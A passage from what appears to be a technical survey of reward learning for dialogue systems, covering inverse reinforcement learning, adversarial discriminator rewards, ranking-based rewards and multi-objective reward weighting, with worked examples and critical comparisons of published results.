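Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, credit Paek and Pieraccini (2008) with proposing to infer a dialogue reward from recordings. The 2008 paper, *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, assessed what such methods could offer developers of commercial telephone systems. Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa (2010) applied the idea to Wizard-of-Oz data in *Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs*. Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, report that the method used linear programming, which finds weights satisfying a list of inequalities like the one above, and did not scale well. Part of the difficulty is that a system's beliefs about its user can take infinitely many values. To check whether a rival policy would earn less than the expert, the algorithm has to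 estimate the value of beliefs that never occur in the recordings. Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2014), in *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare*, learned the reward, the users' intents and a model of how users behave from healthcare dialogues.

A more basic objection to Wizard-of-Oz data is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the demonstrator is an expert at the system's own task, and the hidden human, or wizard, has a different task if he hears the caller directly. Suppose the log shows that the recogniser was 80 per cent sure of "north", but the wizard heard the word plainly and searched at once. Confirming would have raised the system's chance of success by 15 points and taken one more turn, so the algorithm infers from the wizard's choice that a success is worth less than 6.7 turns. A policy trained on that reward would skip confirmations that the system badly needs. Deliberately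 garbling the wizard's input removes the mismatch, but people have little practice at weighing uncertain transcripts, so their choices may be far from the best ones. Rieser and Lemon avoided relying on their wizards' judgement by fitting the reward to users' ratings.

Turn-taking suits the method better because people are good at judging when to speak and when to wait, but hardly anyone could say how many points to deduct for a half-second pause. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for micro-turn management*, Kim, Breslin and colleagues (2014) inferred a reward for these decisions from conversations between people. The resulting policy outperformed a comparable hand-crafted one. The hand-crafted policy used hand-written rules, so the comparison does not show how well a hand-designed reward for pauses would have worked.

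### A discriminator as the reward

Liu and Lane avoided estimating Z by borrowing from generative adversarial networks, which researchers had developed for producing images. Two neural networks train against each other. The generator is the dialogue policy. The discriminator reads a whole dialogue d, turn by turn, and outputs a number D(d) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase

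$$\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\text{demonstrations}}[\log D(d)]+\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\text{policy}}[\log(1-D(d))]$$

so D(d) moves towards 1 for demonstrations and towards 0 for the policy's own dialogues. The policy receives D(d) as its reward when the dialogue ends, and so learns to produce dialogues that the discriminator takes for demonstrations.

The experiment used restaurant enquiries from DSTC2, a public research corpus, with 1,612 training dialogues. Liu and Lane first trained the policy to imitate the system's side of the corpus, then had it talk to a simulated user. They pretrained the discriminator on 500 successful dialogues, drawn from the corpus and the simulations, and 500 random ones. In each round of training after that, the policy held 25 simulated dialogues and the discriminator scored them. Liu and Lane used the scores to update the policy, then trained the discriminator with the same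 25 dialogues as negative examples and successful dialogues from the earlier pool as positive ones.

After 6,000 training dialogues, the policy trained on the learned reward had a success rate 7.4 per cent above that of plain imitation, compared with a gain of 4.2 per cent for a policy trained on a hand-designed reward. The hand-designed reward gave 1 point for each of the user's constraints that the system understood correctly and, if it understood all of them, 1 more for each request it answered. Liu and Lane conclude that this hand-designed reward did not fully match the measure of success.

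They also trained a policy on a third reward, called the oracle, which gives 1 for a successful dialogue and 0 for a failed one. This policy did best, well ahead of the one trained on the partial-credit reward. The oracle is about the simplest reward a designer could write, though like the partial-credit reward it requires the user's goal. The learned reward therefore did better than an elaborate hand-designed reward but worse than a simple one. The simple success reward also did best in the 2022 experiment with a jointly trained user simulator. The learned reward's practical advantage is that it can score a dialogue without the user's goal. All the results come from simulated users, and the paper does not report the number of turns or any human judgements.

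The learned reward also needed more supervision than "learning from demonstrations" suggests, because someone has to label the positive examples as successful. The discriminator was useless with 100 of these examples and brought no clear improvement with 250. The demonstrators were automated systems, although Liu and Lane describe the aim as matching a human agent. In DSTC2, paid participants talked to these earlier systems, so the policy learned to resemble the systems' successful calls.

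Treating all new dialogues as negative examples also penalizes improvements. If the policy discovers a better way to serve the user, the discriminator gives it a low score because it does not appear among the positive examples. To address this, Liu and Lane assumed that users give positive feedback after 10 or 20 per cent of dialogues and added those dialogues to the positive examples. Success improved, but the system again relied on users' verdicts.

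### Why adversarial training is unstable

With equal numbers of examples from both sources, a perfect discriminator would output

$$D(d)=\frac{p_E(d)}{p_E(d)+p_\pi(d)}$$

where p_E and p_π are the probabilities of the dialogue among the demonstrations and under the policy. The reward thus measures how much more common a kind of dialogue is among the demonstrations, and it depends on the policy as much as on the experts.

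Suppose 30 per cent of the demonstrations end with the question "Anything else?" and the policy asks it in 5 per cent of its dialogues. If the dialogues are otherwise alike, those with the question score 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 0.86, and those without it score 0.42. The policy is therefore rewarded for asking, even if no caller ever has anything else to ask. If it then asks in 90 per cent of dialogues, the score for asking falls to 0.25 and the score for not asking rises to 0.88, so the policy has to unlearn the behaviour. If it settles at 30 per cent, all dialogues score 0.5 and the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

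Liu and Lane found that success varied more during training with the discriminator than with the hand-designed reward, and they attribute this to the moving target. A discriminator with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each turn, made training diverge more often than the other designs did. The best discriminator classified only 71 per cent of 1,000 test dialogues correctly. It gave successful dialogues an average probability of 0.59 and failed ones 0.27, a difference that was apparently large enough for the policy to learn from.

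### Guided Dialog Policy Learning

A single score at the end leaves the policy to work out which turn deserved it. Takanobu and colleagues wanted a score for every turn, in a much harder setting. Their corpus, MultiWOZ, contains 10,483 written conversations between people about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services in Cambridge. One person played the system, and a single conversation may cover several services. The reward for taking action a in state s is

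$$\hat r(s,a)=f_\omega(s,a)-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The reward estimator f_ω is a small neural network that learns to give high values to the actions people took in the corpus and low values to the policy's actions. The second term encourages variety, so that the policy doesn't settle on one way of handling a situation when the corpus shows several. An action that the policy takes half the time gains 0.7 points from this term, and one that it takes once in a hundred times gains 4.6. f_ω consists of a learned score for the action and a learned potential-based shaping term.

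After a short period of imitation, training repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of human conversations from the corpus.
2. Let the policy hold conversations with a user simulator.
3. Adjust f_ω to increase its average over the human actions minus its average over the policy's actions.
4. Use the formula to compute a reward for every turn in the simulated conversations.
5. Update the policy with these rewards.

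For example, suppose a user asks for a cheap five-star hotel and the database has none. People in the corpus tend to say so and suggest an alternative, while an untrained policy might book a three-star hotel without asking. Step 3 raises the reward for the first response and lowers it for the second, so the policy receives the lower reward at the turn where it made the mistake.

The table compares the method with others on two simulators, one that follows hand-written rules and one that is a neural network trained on the corpus. ACER and PPO are general reinforcement learning algorithms, trained here with a hand-designed reward of 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn.

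| Policy | Turns, rule-based simulator | Success | Turns, neural simulator | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACER, hand-designed reward | 10.5 | 50.8% | 22.4 | 18.6% |
| PPO, hand-designed reward | 9.8 | 59.1% | 19.2 | 18.3% |
| Liu and Lane's method | 12.5 | 61.2% | 26.9 | 16.4% |
| Guided policy, reward paid at the end | 7.5 | 76.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Guided policy, reward at every turn | 7.6 | 86.5% | 22.4 | 19.7% |
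| People in the corpus | 7.4 | 75.0% | – | – |

The guided policy also uses PPO, so it differs from the policy in the second row only in its reward. On the rule-based simulator, the learned reward increased success by 27 percentage points and shortened dialogues by two turns. About 17 of those points remained when the researchers added up the learned rewards and gave the total at the end of the dialogue, so giving them turn by turn accounts for the other 10.

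With the neural simulator, the lead over PPO shrank to 1.4 points and the dialogues were three turns longer. Takanobu and colleagues blame the simulator, which often gave unreasonable answers. Success rates below 20 per cent show that it was a poor substitute for a user, but the large advantage was still found with only one simulator.

Crowd workers also compared the guided policy with PPO. For each of 100 user goals, three workers read a dialogue from each policy and chose the better one on efficiency, quality and success. The majority preferred the guided policy on efficiency in 74 cases and PPO in 13. The counts were 56 to 18 on quality and 59 to 10 on success, and the remaining cases were ties. The workers only read the dialogues, and the user in every dialogue was the rule-based simulator. Their judgements therefore confirm that the guided policy handled that simulator better, but not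 how well it would serve real customers.

### A second test and a different ranking

Hou and colleagues later ran the guided method on the same corpus, also with a rule-based simulator and the same hand-designed reward, and averaged their results over ten runs. The table includes two versions of their own multi-level reward and a version of adversarial learning that scores whole dialogues.

| Reward | Algorithm | Success | Turns |
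|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | PPO | 86.1% | 8.3 |
| Guided Dialog Policy Learning | PPO | 79.3% | 10.1 |
| Adversarial, whole dialogue | PPO | 83.2% | 10.0 |
| Hand-designed plus multi-level, averaged | PPO | 87.9% | 8.1 |
| Hand-designed plus multi-level, multiplied | PPO | 80.6% | 9.3 |
| Hand-designed | DQN | 84.3% | 8.0 |
| Hand-designed plus multi-level, averaged | DQN | 98.1% | 5.6 |
| Hand-designed plus multi-level, multiplied | DQN | 99.0% | 5.4 |

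Here both adversarial rewards did worse than the hand-designed one. PPO with the hand-designed reward reached a success rate of 86.1 per cent, against 59.1 per cent in the earlier study. That 27-point difference is as large as the learned reward's lead in the earlier study. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so their success rates are not strictly comparable, but the earlier study may have used a weak implementation of the hand-designed reward. Each team also had a reason to tune its own method more carefully than its rivals'. These results do not establish whether the learned or the hand-designed reward is better for MultiWOZ.

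Hou and colleagues blame the instability of adversarial training for the poor showing and take the discriminator out of the loop. It learns from the corpus beforehand, without a policy or a simulator, by distinguishing human actions from artificial ones that another network generates. Its parameters then stay fixed while the policy trains. The idea of fixing the discriminator came from Ziming Li and colleagues in 2020. Hou and colleagues added three levels of judgement. One discriminator scores the domain of the action (trains or hotels, for instance), another the act (informing or booking) and a third the slot (a price or a reference number). If y_d, y_a and y_s are their scores, the rewards are

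$$R_d=y_d,\qquad R_a=y_a\,\sigma(\tau(R_d+b)),\qquad R_s=y_s\,\sigma(\tau(R_a+b))$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ and b (here two constants set by the researchers) control how steeply. If the system books a train when it should only have given information about one, it gets credit for talking about trains but little for the act or the slot. The averaged version of the reward is the mean of the three numbers. The multiplied version uses R_s alone and is close to either 0 or 1.

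These scores supplement the hand-designed reward. With the multiplied version, a turn that resembles the corpus earns nearly 1 point, which roughly cancels the length penalty, so in effect the policy is penalized only for turns that an expert would be unlikely to take. The bonus is not a potential-based shaping term, so it could change which policy is best. In the DQN experiments, it still raised success by 15 points, shortened the dialogues, and brought the policy to its final level much sooner. With PPO, the same version lowered success by more than 5 points. Hou and colleagues suspect that the abrupt jumps between 0 and 1 make PPO's training unstable.

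They also tested the discriminators directly on 7,372 human actions and as many false ones, and the combined scores classified 87 per cent correctly. The false actions came from the wrong domain, such as offering a train to someone who wants a hotel, so the scores may still miss subtler mistakes, like recommending a hotel without the parking the user asked for.

### Learning from a ranking

All these methods treat the demonstrations as equally good. If someone can say which are better, the reward can capture what makes them better, and a policy trained on it might surpass the average demonstrator. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, had already looked for a reward that agreed with preferences between pairs of dialogues, which they calculated from annotators' ratings.

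Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, extend the comparison to several dialogues at a time. Let J(τ) be the sum of the learned rewards in dialogue τ, and number the dialogues from best to worst. One of their two objectives, RewardMLE, maximises the probability of that order:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\succ\dots\succ\tau_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{J(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{k=i}^{N}e^{J(\tau_k)}}$$

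The formula models a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best dialogue from all of them, then of the second best from the rest, and so on. With two dialogues, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. If three dialogues have totals of 2, 1 and 0, the correct order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 49 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if their totals were equal. The other objective, RewardNet, also uses how much the dialogues differ in quality. If their quality scores are 100, 60 and 40, training pushes their learned totals towards values that give shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

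The policy is a language model, BART, that writes complete replies. It learns mainly by weighted imitation, so a recorded reply with a learned reward of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3. Setting all the weights to 1 gives the training method of an existing system, MinTL. The table shows results on MultiWOZ, and the last four rows are averages over five runs. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the system's replies matches the recorded ones. The combined score is BLEU plus the average of the success rate and the rate at which the system offered a suitable hotel, restaurant or other entity.

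| System | Success | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL, plain imitation | 74.9% | 17.9 | 97.8 |
| CASPI, reward from pairs of dialogues | 82.8% | 17.7 | 104.8 |
| RewardNet, three dialogues at a time | 84.3% | 17.7 | 106.3 |
| RewardMLE, five dialogues at a time | 83.4% | 19.0 | 106.4 |
| RewardNet with direct optimisation of the reward | 84.3% | 18.4 | 106.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a learned reward at all. CASPI, an earlier system, gained 7 points over plain imitation, and ranking more than two dialogues added less than 2 more. The learned reward was especially helpful with little data. RewardMLE scored 100.2 with a fifth of the training dialogues, which was higher than MinTL's score with all of them.

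Feng and colleagues ranked the dialogues by the combined score, which is also the measure they report. The learned reward therefore approximates a hand-designed metric turn by turn, which gives it an advantage over plain imitation in the evaluation. Ten evaluators provided partial independent support when they rated replies to 50 user turns and scored the new model higher for appropriateness and fluency than CASPI and another strong system. No user talked to any of these models. In this benchmark, the system replies to recorded user turns, which stay the same whatever it says. Feng and colleagues also set the discount factor to zero to keep training stable, so the policy maximises only the current turn's reward, and any planning ahead has to come from the learned reward itself.

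### Resemblance to the corpus and plain imitation

An adversarial reward function rewards a system for resembling the recorded conversations, so the system should in principle learn their faults as well as their strengths. The MultiWOZ conversations have many faults. When Takanobu and colleagues scored them, only 75 per cent counted as successful, possibly because users forgot to ask for everything on their list. Only 54 per cent of the information given by the person playing the system was on that list.

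The guided policy did not copy all of this. It succeeded more often than the people, and its score for supplying information implies that at least 90 per cent of what it gave was on the simulated user's list. It did copy the corpus in dialogue length, with a distribution closer to the human one than any rival's. The simulator probably helped it avoid the other faults. A simulated user asks for everything in its goal and nothing else, whereas the human participants were forgetful, as users of a deployed system would be. A policy that has learned to answer questions as people do will therefore score better with the simulator than people scored with those participants.

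Plain imitation also tries to make the policy resemble the expert, and it needs neither a discriminator nor a simulator, but its errors accumulate. A policy that makes a mistake in 5 per cent of turns makes at least one in 34 per cent of eight-turn dialogues, and after a mistake it may be in a situation that no expert encountered, with no example to copy. Training with a simulator lets the policy encounter such situations and learn to recover. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, this training mattered more than the source of the reward. Imitation alone gave their PPO policy a success rate of about 33 per cent, and further training raised it to between 79 and 88 per cent with every reward they tried.

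An inferred reward has a further advantage over imitation if conditions change. A reward that captured how much a success is worth would lead a policy to confirm more often when the recogniser gets worse, whereas an imitator would confirm as often as before. A discriminator that only recognises typical dialogues would not have this effect, and none of these experiments tested a policy under conditions unlike those in its recordings. Imitation is the safer choice where recordings are plentiful, conditions are stable and no good simulator exists.

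### Demonstrations and conversational language models

The adversarial dialogue experiments of 2018 to 2021 used an earlier generation of systems, in which small neural networks chose dialogue acts from a fixed list. Li and colleagues had already applied the approach to open-ended replies in 2018, training on about 157,000 three-turn exchanges from film scripts. In earlier adversarial training, a policy could end up giving the same ungrammatical reply to everything. Li and colleagues therefore rewarded variety and scored each word separately, and they report better replies than those of earlier models. The experts in this case were screenwriters, and resembling film dialogue is a questionable goal for an assistant that gives practical information.

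Developers of today's assistants usually begin with plain imitation, by training the model on replies that people or stronger models have written. The same replies also imply a reward. If a policy maximises a reward r minus the KL penalty with weight β, then the best policy π* satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where π₀ is the starting model and c(x) depends only on the prompt. If the experts' replies come from π*, the reward for a reply is higher the more the experts favour it compared with the starting model. The extra reward exactly offsets the penalty for giving that reply more often. The term c(x) is one more thing that demonstrations cannot reveal, but it does not affect which reply is best.

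Nobody can compute π* directly, because experts leave only samples of their replies. Self-play fine-tuning (2024) pairs each demonstration with the model's own reply to the same prompt, trains the model to prefer the demonstration, and repeats the process with the improved model. Generative adversarial distillation (2025) is closer to Liu and Lane's scheme. Its demonstrations come from a stronger language model, and a separate discriminator learns to score them above the replies of the model in training. The discriminator's score is the reward, and both networks continue to learn.

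These comparisons need no human judges, because the demonstration is always labelled as better than the model's reply. If the model's reply was better in 30 per cent of cases, 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the experts write longer replies or use more headings, a discriminator can also use those features to identify their replies, and training would then favour length and headings. Once the discriminator can no longer tell the model's replies from the experts', the reward can't guide further improvement. That requires information about which replies are better than others, such as the rankings that Feng and colleagues used.

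## Combining several objectives in one reward

A dialogue can be good in one respect and bad in another, but reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise. Scalarisation turns several measurements into one number, usually with a weighted sum:

$$f(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{w})=\sum_{m} w_m\,r_m$$

Here r_m is the reward for objective m and w_m is its weight. The standard reward for task-oriented systems, 20 for success minus 1 per turn, is a weighted sum of two objectives. The weights determine which policy earns the most reward, but some policies that a developer might reasonably want are not optimal under any weights.

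### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

Suppose a developer can choose among four policies for the restaurant guide. The last three columns show each policy's average reward for three sizes of success bonus, with 1 point deducted for each turn.

| Policy | Success rate | Average turns | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 40 | Bonus of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 6 | 10 | 26 | 154 |
| B | 0.90 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 171 |
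| C | 0.94 | 14 | 4.8 | 23.6 | 174 |
| D | 0.83 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 158.5 |

Policy A earns the most reward with any bonus below 30, B between 30 and 125, and C above 125. Raising the bonus from 29 to 31 would therefore replace A with B, which succeeds 10 percentage points more often but takes three more turns. B would remain the best policy if the bonus then rose to 124. Training can usually reach far more than four policies, so behaviour tends to change in smaller steps.

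One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, B dominates any policy that succeeds 85 per cent of the time in 10 turns. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, which includes all four policies in the table. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that a weighted sum with positive weights always selects a policy on the front, because any improvement on one objective without a loss on another would raise the sum. If a weight is zero, a dominated policy can tie with one on the front, as when turns have zero weight and C ties with a policy that needs 20 turns for the same success rate.

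D is on the front, but no bonus makes it the best of the policies. It beats A only if the bonus is above 50, because its extra 3 percentage points of success must outweigh 1.5 extra turns, and it beats B only if the bonus is below about 21. D comes closest at a bonus of 30, where A and B both earn 18 and D earns 17.4. On a graph of success against turns, D lies below the straight line from A to B. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) calls the part of the front that weighted sums can select the "convex coverage set".

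How much missing D matters depends on the service. A developer could assign each caller to A or B by coin toss, which gives a success rate of 0.85 in 7.5 turns on average, better than D. But half the callers would get the nine-turn system. If every caller must get the same system and it can average at most 8 turns, D is the most successful policy available.

### One model for every weighting

Training a separate policy for every possible bonus takes a great many dialogues. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model that learns values for all weightings, and then used it to choose a weighting. They gave success a weight w between 0 and 1 and length the weight 1 − w, scaled so that w = 0.5 is the standard reward. In the usual units, the success bonus is

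$$\frac{20\,w}{1-w}$$

so w = 0.6 makes a success worth 30 turns and w = 0.7 makes it worth about 47.

At the start of each training dialogue with a user simulator, the program draws random weights, which it uses to compute the reward. A Gaussian process then learns Q(b, a, w), the expected return of taking action a in belief state b when the weights are w. A dialogue with one weighting also improves the estimates for similar weightings. After 3,000 dialogues, the researchers tested the model at nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and plotted success and dialogue length against the weight. Producing the same curves with separately trained policies took 9,000 dialogues.

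In all six domains, success rose with w and then levelled off. The researchers chose a weight by hand, near but not at the edge of this plateau, because the model's estimates might be inaccurate. They then trained ordinary policies for 4,000 dialogues with the corresponding bonus and compared them with policies trained on the standard bonus of 20. During the model's training, the simulator garbled 15 per cent of the user's inputs.

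| Domain | Weight chosen | Bonus used | Success with 20 | Success with new bonus | Turns with 20 | Turns with new bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 0.4 | 14 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 0.6 | 30 | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 0.6 | 47 | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 0.7 | 30 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
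| Televisions | 0.6 | 30 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 0.7 | 47 | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

(The weights and bonuses for San Francisco do not match, so the paper has probably swapped restaurants and hotels in one of the two places.)

Success improved significantly in five domains, most of all for laptops, where a user can set 11 search constraints. It fell significantly for Cambridge restaurants, the simplest domain, with three constraints. Ultes and colleagues chose the wrong weight there because the shared model's curves differed from those of separately trained policies. They suspect that the formula relating one weighting to another caused the difference. It adds the effect of the weights to the effect of the belief state, so raising w makes a confirmation question more attractive by the same amount whether the system's confidence in what the user said is 73 or 98 per cent.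 They note that a minimum weight for success would have prevented the mistake.

Much of the improvement must have a cause other than a different trade-off between success and dialogue length. For televisions and San Francisco hotels, success rose with no increase in turns. The laptop policy trained with the bonus of 47 earns 2.2 points under the standard formula, while the policy trained on that formula earns only 1.4. This could not happen if training had found the best policy for each reward. A larger bonus probably stands out more clearly from the turn penalties and so makes learning easier. With longer training, the policies trained on the standard bonus might have caught up.

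### Policies that take the weights as input

Ultes and colleagues used the shared model mainly to find one good weighting. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan wanted to be able to change the weighting after training, so that the same system could be brief with a driver and thorough with someone planning a holiday. Their neural network takes the state and the weights as input. For each action, it predicts the return from success and the return from turns separately.

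Keeping the two predictions apart allows the network to reuse what it has learned under other weights. Suppose it has found policy B while training with a bonus of 20 and policy A while training with a bonus of 40, so that each policy goes with the wrong bonus. An update that looks only at the predictions for a bonus of 20 will build on B's 9 points. The method of Yang and colleagues, envelope Q-learning, also looks at the predictions stored under other weights. It finds A's 0.80 successes and 6 turns, works out that they are worth 10 points with a bonus of 20, and learns from those instead. In symbols, the network learns to predict

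$$\mathbf{y}=\mathbf{r}+\gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*),\qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*)=\arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}')$$

where s′ is the next state, **w** is the present weighting, and **w**′ runs over a sample of others. Each recorded turn serves for 32 sampled weightings.

The dialogue experiment used the Cambridge restaurant task, with 3,000 simulated training sessions and a simulated recognition error rate of 15 per cent. The test consisted of 5,000 dialogues, each with a hypothetical user whose weights were drawn at random. Utility is the reward calculated with that user's weights.

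| Policy | Success | Turns | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.2 on success | 87.6% | 7.4 | 2.53 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 on success | 88.2% | 8.9 | 2.13 |
| Fixed weight of 0.8 on success | 85.3% | 9.4 | 1.84 |
| Weights as input, ordinary updates | 86.4% | 8.1 | 2.38 |
| Weights as input, envelope updates | 89.5% | 8.1 | 2.65 |

The envelope policy had the highest average utility, but it led the best fixed policy by only 0.12, and the published margin of error for each figure is 0.22. A graph of success rate against the user's weight on success shows more clearly that the policy responds to its weights. The envelope policy's success rate rises with that weight, while the fixed policies' rates stay the same.

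Among the fixed policies, the one with the highest weight on success succeeded least often and had the longest dialogues. Yang and colleagues suspect that a reward given only at the end provides the learner with too little guidance. But in the experiments with six domains, a larger bonus apparently helped. In both studies, the weights seem to have affected how well the algorithm learned as well as what it optimized. A curve of success against weight after a few thousand dialogues therefore shows what this training can reach, which may be well short of the true Pareto front.

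Language models can take weights as input too. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes linear weights as ubiquitous in the field, and notes that the user's weights can change partway through an episode without retraining. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes a method that takes less compute, in which developers train one model per objective and average the models' parameters using the chosen weights. For example, a developer could average a thorough model with a brief one. However, the average of two good models may not be the best model for the averaged reward.

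### When weights do not have the intended effect

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm generates several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages the reply. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that adding up several rewards before this step loses information. For example, if two replies are scored on two criteria worth 1 point each, and one reply meets neither criterion while the other meets one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second reply meets both criteria.

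The proposed remedy is to normalise each reward separately and then add the results. The reply that meets both criteria now has an advantage of 1.41, and the one that meets only one has 0.71. In five training runs with a small model that learned to call software tools, this method produced more correct calls and better formatting than GRPO.

However, separate normalisation also changes what a weight means. Suppose a group contains two dialogues, one that succeeds in nine turns and one that fails in eight. After normalisation with equal weights, the successful dialogue gains 0.71 for success and loses 0.71 for length, so the two tie. They would still tie if the successful dialogue had taken 30 turns. Larger groups reduce this effect, but the number of turns that a success is worth still varies from group to group. To keep that number fixed, a developer would have to add the rewards before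 normalising.

Liu and colleagues also report that changing the weights does not always change behaviour as intended. If one objective is much easier than the others, the model often mainly optimises that one, whatever the weights. A more reliable method is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one, for example by giving points for brevity only to correct answers. In their tests, this improved the more important objective more than raising its weight did.

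A reward can also weight the turns of a conversation. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) trains an assistant to infer its user's preferences. Each turn receives a reward for an inference that is complete, informative, consistent and free of made-up details, and the reward for the dialogue is a weighted sum over the turns. A discount factor is a special case in which the weights shrink by a constant ratio from each turn to the next.

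### Changing the weights during training

ByteDance uses dialogue systems to answer customers' questions and to offer loans by phone. A reply about a loan has to state the customer's credit limit and interest correctly and should sound natural. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, found that simply adding a reward for accurate reasoning to one for good replies worsened both the reasoning and the replies and made training less stable. Their system, MORE, separates the two rewards and adjusts their weights during training.

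In each round, the model first practises on the customer's data by filling in masked details, such as a credit limit, and calculating amounts, such as a day's interest on 10,000 yuan. It earns 1 point for each correct answer. A frozen copy of this model then serves as the reference for a KL penalty, which helps the policy keep its figures right. Next, the policy writes several candidate replies. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, scores them for naturalness, consistency with the customer's data, fidelity to the conversation, coverage of the customer's needs and lack of repetition. A further score measures overlap with a reference reply.

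For each of these n rewards, the algorithm computes the gradient, which indicates how strongly the reward would change the model at that moment. It ranks the rewards by the size of their gradients and sets the weights to

$$\lambda_j=1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}(j)-1}{n}$$

With five rewards, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. GRPO then trains the policy on the weighted sum.

An objective can have a large gradient even if customers don't care about it. If naturalness is easy to improve, it may get the highest weight for that reason alone, a problem Liu and colleagues observed with easy rewards. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also gives more weight to objectives that have more influence on the model's updates. Such methods can require much more computation. According to *SAW* (2026), training with one that computes a separate gradient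 for each of n objectives takes 1 + n times the usual computation, or six times with five objectives.

If the weights differ between candidate replies to the same prompt, as the published algorithm indicates, a reply can also score higher on every measure and still earn a lower total reward. With two rewards, the weights are 1 and 0.5. Suppose one reply scores 0.6 for naturalness and 0.9 for accuracy, and accuracy has the higher weight. Its total is 1.2. If a second reply scores 0.7 for naturalness and 0.95 for accuracy, but naturalness has the higher weight, its total is 1.175.

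Li and colleagues tested MORE on 6,230 examples from sales calls, on 2,000 from customer service, and on the public MultiWOZ benchmark. For training, they used 30,000 sales and 12,000 customer-service examples. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's scores on the sales data, where higher is better. Each of the last three rows gives scores with one part of the method removed.

| Version | Naturalness | Reasoning | Fidelity | Coverage |
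|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded replies | 0.77 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.43 |
| Best rival on each measure | 1.29 | 1.44 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| MORE | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Without adaptive weights | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Without separate stages | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| Without reasoning practice | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

Adaptive weights mattered most for naturalness, and practice with customers' data mattered most for reasoning. The paper does not report which fixed weights replaced the adaptive ones, so other fixed weights might have done better. The judge also supplied most of the training rewards, which favours MORE over versions trained in other ways. As a partly independent check, professional annotators rated 241 replies per model, and they also preferred MORE on all five qualities they judged.

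MORE's combined score on MultiWOZ was 107.4, which Li and colleagues report as 3.8 per cent above the best earlier system. They list RewardNet, the reward learned from rankings, at 102.2. Feng and colleagues had themselves reported up to 106.8 for RewardNet. Differences in data or scoring may explain the discrepancy, but MORE's lead over RewardNet could be less than one point.

In a 14-day live test, the share of customers reached by phone who completed the transaction was 30 per cent higher in relative terms than with the previous, scripted system. In customer service, where the previous system retrieved prepared answers, satisfaction rose by 1.1 per cent and transfers to human staff fell by 1.8 per cent. Neither old system wrote its own replies, so the test shows the benefit of replacing them with a trained language model and does not isolate the effect of the reward weights.

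Another live test compared MORE with human sales staff. The automated calls achieved about 89 per cent of the human callers' conversion rate and about 60 per cent of the human callers' improvement over making no call. These figures imply that customers who received no call converted at roughly 72 per cent of the human callers' rate, so most of the transactions would have happened without a call.

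### Rewarding the weakest objective

A weighted sum lets a very high score on one objective make up for a very low one on another. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, give the example of a support assistant that learns to sound warm while providing no real help. Suppose one reply scores 0.95 for warmth and 0.25 for help, and another scores 0.55 and 0.60. The first has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.575. Ranking the replies by their lower score reverses the order, with 0.25 against 0.55. The average and the minimum both belong to a family of formulas for two scores a and b:

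$$M_p(a,b)=\left(\frac{a^p+b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weaker score more weight, and as p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum.

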